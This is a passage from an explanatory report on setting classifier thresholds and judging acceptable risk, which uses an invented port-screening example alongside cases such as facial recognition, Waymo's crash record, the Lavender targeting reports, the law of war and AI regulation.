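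A default threshold can also be one chosen for a different use. ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018) describes a test that used Amazon's service to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the service's default confidence threshold of 80% suited general uses, and that it recommended 99% where highly accurate matches mattered, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). A spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs and chairs, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A police force that kept the default would therefore have used a threshold meant for less demanding uses.

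British police chose their threshold for suggesting a match deliberately, but wrong matches and missed matches harm different people. Police forces search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs for faces that match a suspect's. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month.

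A lower threshold gives investigators more leads and exposes more people to wrongful suspicion. The UK government's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests points out that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match, which reduces the harm from a false alarm but doesn't remove it. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a wrong match.

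### When inspectors can open only 200 containers

Under the cost rule, the port should open all 585 flagged containers, but suppose it has staff to open only 200. If inspectors pick at random among the flagged containers, they find about 31 dangerous ones. If they start with the highest scores, they find about 67, more than twice as many. The 185 containers that score above 0.7 include 66 dangerous ones, and the next 15 include about one more.

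Calibration matters less for choosing which containers to inspect, because inspectors need only the order of the scores for that. They still need probabilities to decide whether 200 inspections are enough. Of the next containers in line, 6% are dangerous, so each extra inspection prevents an average loss of 0.06 × 51, or about 3 units. The port would gain by paying for overtime, even if each inspection cost nearly three times as much as usual.

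Ignoring capacity limits can make a tool look better than it is. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* warns that studies of precision medicine may overestimate its benefits for this reason.

Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, built a model of this problem for intelligence work. In their invented example, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day. Ten contain useful information, and the analyst has time to look at 100. Two systems are available to pick out the useful ones:

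| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy | Useful images found per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | – | – | 0.1 |
| First system | 62% | 2% | 98% | 3 |
| Second system | 10% | 1% | 99% | 1 |

The second system is more accurate, but the images it flags are only a third as likely to be useful. The first system flags about 206 images, six of them useful, or about three in every 100. The second flags about 101, one of them useful. Ish and colleagues conclude that buyers should work out how people will use a system before choosing a measure to judge it by.

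Which system is better can also depend on how many cases people have time to check. Suppose one classifier flags 50 containers, 40 of them dangerous, and another flags 585, 90 of them dangerous. If inspectors see only the labels and can open 50 containers, they find 40 dangerous ones with the first classifier and about eight with the second. If they can open 585, they find 90 with the second classifier and about 43 with the first, including about three among the 535 unflagged containers they open.

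In RAND's model, analysts see only whether the system labels an item "useful" or "not useful", and the best threshold usually flags exactly as many items as they can review. If the system flags more, analysts choose at random from a pool with a smaller share of useful items. If it flags fewer, they spend their remaining time on unflagged items without the system's help. The threshold should therefore change with staffing. The model assumes that all useful items are equally valuable and take equally long to review, and it fits a daily batch better than an alarm that may sound at any time.

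### What a second scan is worth

Information obtained before a decision is worth only as much as it improves the decision. Suppose the port can X-ray a flagged container before deciding whether to open it. As before, the X-ray is as good as the classifier, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

Without the X-ray, the port opens the container at an expected cost of 0.85. With it, a suspicious image raises the probability of danger to 77%, so inspectors open the container. A clear image lowers the probability to 1.9%, just below the threshold of 1.96%, so they load it. Across all 585 flagged containers, this policy produces about 25 false alarms and nine misses:

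expected cost = (24.75 × 1 + 9 × 50) / 585 = 0.81

The X-ray avoids about 470 unnecessary inspections, but the cost of its nine misses offsets nearly all the savings. The net gain before rounding is 0.035 units per container, or 3.5% of the cost of a false alarm, so even a small cost of delay outweighs it.

Vickers and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the cost of a test when its price is unknown. They ask how many people a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the port would X-ray at most 1,000 containers to find one dangerous one, each X-ray costs a thousandth as much as a miss, or 0.05 units, which is more than the X-ray saves.

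The gain is small because a clear X-ray only just changes the best decision. A suspicious image multiplies the odds of danger by 18, and a clear one divides them by 9.5, so the result can move a container across the 2% threshold only if its probability of danger starts between about 0.11% and 16%. A flagged container, at 15.4%, is just inside that range, while an unflagged one, at 0.106%, is just outside it. X-raying unflagged containers would therefore change no decisions and save nothing.

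The port can do much better by using the scores as well as the labels. Of the 400 containers that score between 0.5 and 0.7, 6% are dangerous, which is well inside the range. X-raying only these would cut their expected cost from 0.94 to 0.35 each, provided the X-ray is equally reliable for them. Containers that score above 0.7 are dangerous often enough that inspectors should open them even after a clear X-ray, so X-raying them first wastes time.

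A better scan would also change the answer. If the X-ray caught 99% of dangerous containers instead of 90%, scanning every flagged container would lower the expected cost from 0.85 to 0.12. Perfect information would lower it to zero, so if the port knows only that a container was flagged, no further check on it can be worth more than 0.85. An analyst can therefore rule out any check that costs more than that without estimating how accurate it is.

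### When a mistake can be undone

Instead of opening or loading a container now, the port can also hold it for the next ship. Suppose holding costs 0.1 units, and a container has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Loading it has an expected cost of 0.50, and opening it 0.99. If someone can find out what it contains before the next ship leaves, holding costs little more than 0.1 in total, so a 1% chance of danger justifies a delay even though it doesn't justify an inspection. If nobody will learn anything in the meantime, holding only adds 0.1 to the cost of the same decision.

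Waiting is worth more when the alternative is irreversible. Suppose an analyst believes with 96% probability that a building is military, and a commander judges that striking a civilian building would be 20 times as bad as leaving a military one standing. The threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%, so the simple rule favors a strike. If leaving a military building standing counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm of striking is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. If a new satellite image could settle the question, waiting for it would avoid nearly all of that harm. The commander should wait unless the delay would do at least 80% as much harm as never striking the building. A one-day delay would rarely do that much harm when the target is a fixed building.

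A commander who waits until tomorrow can still strike, and can use tomorrow's image to decide whether to. This advantage disappears if the chance to act is about to pass, as it is for an air-defense crew facing a missile.

### Decision curves

People often disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin developed a way to compare models despite such disagreements. They infer how a patient weighs the two mistakes from the lowest probability of disease at which the patient would accept treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

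The method converts false positives into the equivalent number of true positives and subtracts them:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. A decision curve plots net benefit against t for the model, for treating everyone and for treating no one. The table gives the net benefit at four points on the port's curve, multiplied by 10,000, so a value of 80 is as good as finding 80 dangerous containers per 10,000 with no false alarms.

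| Times as bad as a false alarm a miss is | Threshold | Open every container | Open flagged containers | Open none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90.1 | 89.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 2% | −98 | 80 | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | −1,000 | 35 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | −2,375 | −34 | 0 |

Opening the flagged containers is the best of these three policies for anyone who considers a miss between 5.5 and 940 times as bad as a false alarm. People can disagree widely about how bad a fire would be and still agree to open the flagged containers. Someone who puts the ratio at 4 should raise the cutoff to 0.7, which gives a net benefit of 36.

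The curve also shows why the port's Brier score was worse than no screening, even though the flags are useful. Flores and colleagues point out that the Brier score averages a model's performance over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Thresholds above 0.5 make sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss, which no port would believe. They recommend averaging only over thresholds that someone might reasonably choose.

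Medical researchers now use decision curves for many kinds of models. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies one to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, and so whether the patient needs more extensive surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so they considered a missed cancer between 19 and 1.5 times as bad as unnecessary extensive surgery. In a test on 894 women, the model had a higher net benefit across that range than extensive surgery for everyone or for no one. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, however, its net benefit was only slightly higher than that of extensive surgery for everyone (0.44 versus about 0.43), because nearly half of the tumors were malignant.

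A more recent study of breast cell samples, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, set the range of probability thresholds for sending a sample to an expert in advance, at 5% to 30%. The model did better than both alternatives over most of that range. Van Calster and colleagues consider this kind of analysis essential when reporting on a medical model. But in June 2026, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complained in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that researchers still rarely report net benefit at relevant thresholds. Many instead calculate their results at an arbitrary cutoff of 0.5.

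A good decision curve doesn't prove that patients will do better. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients by causing the outcomes it predicts, even if its predictions are accurate after it is introduced. The models that learned from doctors' past decisions to withdraw life support carry this risk.

### Can anyone put a number on a death?

The most serious objection to this approach is that some harms can't be expressed as numbers. Ish and colleagues give the example of a missile warning system, where a false alarm disrupts a base's work and a miss kills people. They argue that these harms aren't in the same units. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, uses the method but concedes that nobody can measure the gains and losses in most medical decisions.

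The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody states it. Someone who acts on a calibrated probability of 10% but not 9% is treating a miss as about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Inspectors who refuse to name a number still make this trade-off when they choose which containers to open.

A threshold mathematically implies a ratio between the harms of the two mistakes, but that ratio may not reflect anyone's values. If the port opens only 200 containers, it stops at a point where about 6% are dangerous, which implies that missing a dangerous container is about 16 times as bad as opening a safe one. But the port stops there because it has too few inspectors. The implied ratio is also misleading when the scores are miscalibrated. The port's cutoff of 0.5 seems to treat both mistakes as equally bad, though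 at most about 6% of the containers just above it are dangerous. It is best to ask the decision-maker whether they agree with the implied ratio, since it may surprise them and make them want to change the threshold.

The formula also assumes that harms add up, so that 50 false alarms are as bad as one miss. That is reasonable for inspections, but 20 dangerous containers on one ship may be far worse than 20 on separate ships. Some rules can't be expressed as a ratio. For example, the laws of war forbid a deliberate attack on a school in civilian use, whatever the military gain. A single ratio can also be wrong for many of the people it affects. Flores and colleagues note that patients with prostate cancer differ in how they weigh a longer life against the side effects of treatment, so research can't produce one correct threshold for all of them.

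Ish and colleagues avoid assigning a value to a miss by reporting how many useful items an analyst would still miss after a given amount of work. For the port, 185 inspections leave 34 dangerous containers on ships, and 585 leave ten. The decision-maker can consider whether finding 24 more dangerous containers justifies 400 more inspections, 376 of them on harmless cargo. That choice still implies a ratio, since anyone who refuses the extra inspections is treating a miss as less than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. But people can compare outcomes they can picture, without having to assign a value to a sailor's life.

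## How much risk of error is acceptable, and who may accept it?

Even if inspectors open all 585 flagged containers at the invented port, ten dangerous ones still end up on ships. Those ten are the port's residual risk, the risk that remains after all its precautions. Opening more containers would lower that risk, but someone has to decide when it is low enough. Engineers, psychologists, regulators and philosophers have proposed different ways to justify that decision.

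### What society already tolerates

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using history to decide how much risk is acceptable. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so a new technology would be acceptable if it was no riskier than existing activities with similar benefits. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated money value of activities such as driving, flying and skiing, and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk when an activity is voluntary. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as risky.

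Critics soon showed that the results of these formulas depended heavily on the assumptions and on how the data were handled. A deeper problem is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't stop it. A container ship catches fire about every 17 days, but that doesn't show that sailors think cheap freight justifies this rate.

### What people say they accept

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's assumption in 1978 by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members considered most of the current risks too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society had already found the right balance. They accepted more risk from things they thought more beneficial. Their answers also depended on qualities that a death rate leaves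 out, such as how much people dread a hazard and how well anyone understands it.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), who repeated the study with minor changes, contrast this approach with theories that define risk only by possible outcomes and their probabilities. The difference matters for classifiers because a missed container that burns a ship and one that ruins some furniture both count as one miss. Sailors may also fear a fire more than separate accidents that kill the same number of people one at a time.

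Surveys have their own weaknesses. Seventy-six members of one organization can't represent a country, and respondents don't have to pay for the safety they ask for. They may also disagree too much for any single limit to satisfy them all. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

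British safety law avoids looking for one threshold. It requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, explained its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which extended a framework from the nuclear industry to other hazards. The framework divides risks into three regions by a person's chance of being killed in a year:

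| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, explains what each region requires. An operator has to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, it has to show that further precautions aren't reasonably practicable, and the higher the risk, the more detailed this demonstration has to be. In the lowest region, it can usually rely on established good practice, provided it is up to date and relevant.

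Suppose the ships a sailor works on carry 50,000 containers a year, all from ports like the invented one, and each undeclared dangerous container has a 1 in 500,000 chance of starting a fire that kills the sailor. Without screening, the ships would carry 500 dangerous containers a year, and the sailor's yearly risk of death from these fires would be 1 in 1,000, which is the limit for workers. With the classifier, they would carry 50, and the risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. This risk is in the middle region, so the ports would still have to look for further precautions.

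Suppose better X-rays would halve the remaining risk for a crew of 25. This would prevent 0.00125 deaths per ship per year on average. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £2,500. If the X-rays cost £5,000 per ship, they would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The British test might still require them, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. HSE has never set a fixed ratio, so the decision is partly a matter of judgment.

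The numbers can also give a false sense of precision. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how engineers use such targets. For a classifier, the main difficulty is evidence. The port's calculation depends on an invented chance of 1 in 500,000. If the true chance were ten times as high, the sailor's risk would be back at the limit even with screening. Showing from experience alone that a yearly risk of death is below one in a million would take about three million person-years without a death. A team that has tested a classifier on 30 dangerous containers can't use the table to show that the classifier's risk is broadly acceptable.

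### No worse than a person

Another possible standard is to accept a classifier if it does at least as well as the people it replaces. This standard is practical because nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable in general. Rejecting a system that makes fewer errors than people also causes harm, though nobody can identify the victims.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has published the most data on this standard. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or about 182 crashes over that distance instead of 1,023. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

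Researchers outside the company have also found a large reduction in crashes. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read Waymo's crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

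The two analyses disagree about where the benefit is greatest. The IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's own analysis found 71% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix, 65% fewer in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The studies counted different kinds of crashes, and Waymo also adjusts the human rate to match the streets its cars use most. A buyer comparing a system with people in one place should therefore ask how errors were defined and how the human rate was calculated.

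### What Waymo's record doesn't cover

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Three of the cars had just entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car slowing traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo, which had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, then stopped them in the rest of the country too, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

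The ban is compatible with the 82% figure, because that figure covers only surface streets. Waymo left freeways out because it hadn't driven enough miles on them for a useful comparison. Its record supports letting the cars continue on city streets, as California did, but doesn't show how they compare with human drivers on freeways.

Even an average that included freeways could hide a serious problem with construction zones. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, or about 27,000 of Waymo's miles. At the average human rate, we would expect about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there as human drivers, we would expect one. Nobody would notice one more crash among 182, but the workers in the closure would be in much greater danger than before.

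The DMV also had evidence that Waymo's earlier fix hadn't worked. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the company had accepted restrictions and made corrections, but the same thing happened again. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped the company's freeway rides in California. Three cars making the same mistake also suggests a shared cause, so other cars could make it too.

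The ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are much safer than people on freeways overall. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and passengers who can't take a driverless car may ride with a human driver who is more likely to crash. But nobody has the freeway data to show that Waymo's cars are that much safer, and the DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates an effective correction.

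The record leaves some other questions open even for city streets:

- Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three in the distance its cars have covered.
- The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers too, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive.
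- The average combines many versions of the software, so a new version could be worse for a while without changing it much.
- The cars have driven only where Waymo operates, which so far means cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit of the data.

Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to establish what is safe enough. The company decides that separately, before releasing new software, by assembling evidence that no unreasonable risk remains.

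A model can also reduce the total number of errors while putting some people in more danger. Suppose the port's inspectors used to find 60 of the 100 dangerous containers without a classifier, and now find 90 with one. If eight of the ten they now miss are containers they would have caught before by smell or by a leaking seal, the ships carrying those eight are in more danger than before. The port still has good reason to use the classifier, and also to keep the old check for the kind of cargo it misses.

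### Limits that no benefit outweighs

All of these standards allow a large enough benefit to justify some harm. Many philosophers object that adding up harms and benefits ignores who is harmed and who benefits, and that people have rights that nobody may trade away. The EU's AI Act has rules of this kind, and since February 2025 it has banned certain uses of AI outright. These include some kinds of social scoring, in which people are rated by their behavior and then treated badly in unrelated situations. A company can't escape that ban by showing that its scores are accurate or profitable.

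Absolute limits are harder to apply to risks than to deliberate acts. If it were always wrong to expose an innocent person to any chance of death, the port could never load a ship. Defenders of absolute limits usually reply that the limits cover only intentional harm, or only risks above a certain size. HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers is much like a limit on the size of a risk. It rules out higher risks almost regardless of cost and allows ordinary trade-offs below it.

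*A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) describes weighing risks, costs and benefits as very likely the most widely used economic method for judging technologies in the United States, applied to everything from gas terminals to a dye in margarine. It argues that biased users are at fault rather than the method itself. The argument is persuasive against complaints about bad estimates or self-interested analysts, but weaker against the objection that even a correct total doesn't justify harming the people who come out worst.

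A port can combine the theories. It can refuse any arrangement that exposes sailors to risk above a fixed limit, keep adding precautions below that limit until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove, and use a comparison with human inspectors as evidence of what is achievable.

### A small error rate, many times over

An error rate that seems acceptable for one case can be too high for a whole program. With an error rate of 10%, a single decision is probably right, but seven independent decisions have a 52% chance (1 − 0.9^7) of including at least one error.

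In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel had used the Lavender system to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. The officers also said the military approved its wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90% of them correct.

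If 10% of 37,000 results were wrong, the system marked about 3,700 people by mistake. That number is uncertain even if the report is accurate. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true number could plausibly be between about 2,600 and 5,100. The estimate would be further off if the sample was unlike the full list, or if the staff and the system relied on the same intelligence. The figure also doesn't measure how many of these people were attacked, or how many bystanders died in strikes on actual militants.

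The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts have to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle this dispute, or the one over reports that officers spent only seconds on each review, without the records.

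Whichever account is right, the choice of who approves such a system should take into account the total number of expected errors. An officer who reviews one name sees a 90% chance of being right, but the person who approves the use of the whole list accepts thousands of expected errors. This much larger decision is easy to overlook because it can look like a technical choice of software or threshold. The report to that person should therefore give the expected number of errors over the whole planned use, as well as the error rate.

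### Doubt in the law of war

The law of war's main rules for acting on uncertain information are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is. Article 50 adds that in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. The Pentagon rejected these presumptions for years, but in July 2023 it changed its law-of-war manual to require a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

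None of these rules specifies how probable it must be that a target is military. Britain said when it joined the treaty that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in 2009 guidance that the standard is less strict than in a criminal trial and depends on how much certainty can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances. So a soldier under fire may lawfully act with less certainty than a planner who has a week to decide.

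The law rules out some scores as too low. A 60% chance that someone is a fighter leaves doubt in any ordinary sense of the word, so the minimum is well above 50%. Whether 90% is enough is disputed. Someone who knows only that one in ten names on a list is wrong has an obvious reason to doubt each one. A commander would reply that human intelligence is never certain either, and that a separate check of each name can remove much of the doubt.

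The duty to verify also means that a high probability isn't always sufficient. Suppose 95 of the 100 buildings inside a base's old boundary are military. A planner who knows nothing else can say that each building is 95% likely to be military, but has verified nothing about any particular one. If a new photograph is available within the hour, striking without looking at it could still break the rule. The break-even threshold described earlier can't replace this duty, because a commander who values the target highly enough could use it to justify a strike at almost any probability.

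The strike in Minab shows a weakness in the presumption about schools. The presumption helps only if someone is in doubt, and a record that labels a building as military without qualification removes the doubt. The duty to verify is then the only protection. The reported warnings that the intelligence was old would have been a reason both to doubt the label and to check it. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict demands taking the strike seriously, to learn from it and prevent the next failure.

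### Who has the authority to accept what remains

An analyst can report that ten dangerous containers will probably be on the ships, but neither the analyst nor the model can accept that risk. Someone with authority over the port has to decide whether it is acceptable and answer for the decision later. Official rules differ in how clearly they identify that person.

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deliberately doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organization is ready to bear to reach its goals. NIST reasons that the right level depends on the use, the law and the norms of a field, and can change over time. It asks organizations to define their own tolerance and to document the remaining risk for buyers and users. It also advises stopping development and use when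 severe harm is occurring or imminent, until someone can manage the risk. An organization can follow the whole framework and still choose a tolerance that the people exposed to the risk would reject.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to identify foreseeable risks and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must then control the remaining risks and give users the information and training they need. After these steps, the residual risk from each hazard and from the whole system must be "judged to be acceptable". For most high-risk uses, the provider makes that judgment itself, and no outside body checks the system before it is sold.

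Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

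These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act, which include parts of policing, border control, hiring and access to public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it is August 2, 2028. The act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The port's classifier would probably fall outside the high-risk list too, because the list mainly covers decisions about people and a few kinds of infrastructure.

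Military organizations often give the clearest answer to who may accept a risk, because they tie the size of the risk to a rank. The US Defense Department's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is, and assigns each level of risk to an official:

| Level of risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The senior acquisition official of the service, such as the Army or Navy |
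| Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programs |
| Medium or low | The manager of the program |

An accident that could kill someone counts as at least a medium risk, however unlikely it is, unless the program eliminates the hazard. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree to any serious or high risk, so a manager under pressure to finish a project cannot act alone in accepting a large risk to others.

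Approval for air strikes has worked in a similar way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president, according to Marc Garlasco, who ran high-value targeting at the Pentagon. In the reports about Lavender, officers said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. The Israeli military said it doesn't carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

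Limits based on expected civilian deaths can fail when the target is misidentified. Suppose a database lists a building as military, with no civilians inside, but there is a 4% chance that it is a school with 100 people in it. The expected number of civilian deaths is 4, but the approval form will show zero because whoever filled it in treated the label as certain. The strike may then need only a junior officer's approval. An approval rule based on expected harm should include the chance that the classification is wrong. Otherwise, strikes based on very uncertain labels can be approved with too little scrutiny.

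### Who bears the harm

The person with the authority to accept a risk is often not the person exposed to it. At the port, shippers pay for delays and the port pays for inspections, but a fire kills sailors. This difference in who bears the harm can change the decision even if everyone calculates correctly.

Suppose a miss still costs 50 times as much as a false alarm in total, but only a tenth of that cost falls on the port. If the port considers only its own losses, a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, so under the break-even rule it should open a container only if the chance of danger is above 1 in 6, or 16.7%. A flagged container has a 15.4% chance of being dangerous, so the port would load all 585 flagged containers unopened, even though opening them would clearly be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted.

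One remedy is to make the decision-maker pay for harm to others, through liability or insurance. Another is to give the people exposed to the risk a say in the decision. Waymo's passengers choose to get into the car and can see its safety record, but the construction workers on Route 101 did not choose to have driverless cars near them. By Starr's reasoning, and that of most people he wrote about, the workers are entitled to a much stricter standard, which the DMV imposed on their behalf.

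Representatives may also fail to speak for everyone at risk. A regulator may be close to the industry, and a user's representative in a weapons program speaks for the soldiers who will operate the system, not for the civilians near its targets. Under the AI Act, many public bodies will have to describe which groups a high-risk system could harm before they use it. Describing these groups is less than consulting them, but it makes them harder to overlook.

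In war, the people in the most danger can't take part in the decision. Nobody could ask the families in Minab what error rate they would accept for a target database. The presumption of civilian status and the duty to verify partly make up for this by protecting people who can't object, so a commander has less freedom to relax those rules than a port has to adjust its own threshold.

The port can ask the seafarers' union how much risk its members would accept. It could show them how many dangerous containers would remain on ships after 185 inspections and after 585. The sailors might insist on 585, or accept fewer in exchange for better firefighting equipment. They might also know which kinds of cargo tend to catch fire, which would improve the estimate.

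## How should the answers reach the decision-maker, and do they change decisions?

An analyst may spend a week finding out where a classifier fails and then have half a page to tell a minister. The minister's next step depends on which answers fit and how the minister understands them. Three recent guides give advice on this, but researchers have done little to test whether following such advice leads to better decisions.

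### Three guides for three readers

The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The report concerns British ministers and senior officials who read a finished assessment based on many sources and never see the model. Hughes and colleagues therefore leave the technical questions to the analyst, who has to weigh the model's error rates and allow for them in the conclusion.

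CSET's framework is for military commanders who decide whether and where to use a system. It covers scope, data (discussed earlier) and human-machine interaction. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to find out which tasks and conditions a system is meant for. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. They are also wary of language models sold as all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, write plans and send orders to drones, because users will try them on untested tasks. On human-machine interaction, they treat the person and the model as a single system. CSET adds that an organization can have biases too, such as rushing or understaffing a decision because it overrates its software.

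The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, concerns people who are deciding whether to use force. They need to know an output's uncertainties, assumptions and biases. Holland Michel gives examples of each in Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*:

- A satellite position is never exact, so there is uncertainty about which building a signal came from.
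- Software may assume that any aircraft flying toward a base at more than 300 knots is a threat, but airliners do this too.
- A system that treats everyone with a gun as a threat is biased against farmers guarding their livestock.

Whether a model's limitations matter depends on the decision. In June 2015, an airstrike on a bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The software used to estimate civilian harm had predicted little, but it didn't account for the explosives in the factory going off. That omission might have made no difference in open country. A military official said afterwards that anyone who knew the target was a bomb factory should not have assumed the estimate was accurate.

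Suppose the port's classifier adds points when a shipper has changed its phone number. Under the Turing Institute's approach, the analyst would test how well the classifier works and reflect any weakness in a confidence rating. Before using the classifier on a new route, a port manager following CSET would ask whether shippers on that route change their numbers more often. An inspector following Holland Michel would ask whether this shipper had an innocent reason for the change. A port could use all three checks, because they apply at different times.

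Hughes and colleagues propose a single rating for a model's reliability, but Holland Michel argues that different kinds of uncertainty need different measures, and that they become harder to express in one figure when they interact. Hughes and colleagues also expect decision-makers to want less assurance as they grow used to AI, so that expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Wanting less assurance would be reasonable if the models had proved reliable. But growing comfort is weak evidence that the briefings are no longer needed, because people also relax after a run of correct outputs, even when they know the error rate.

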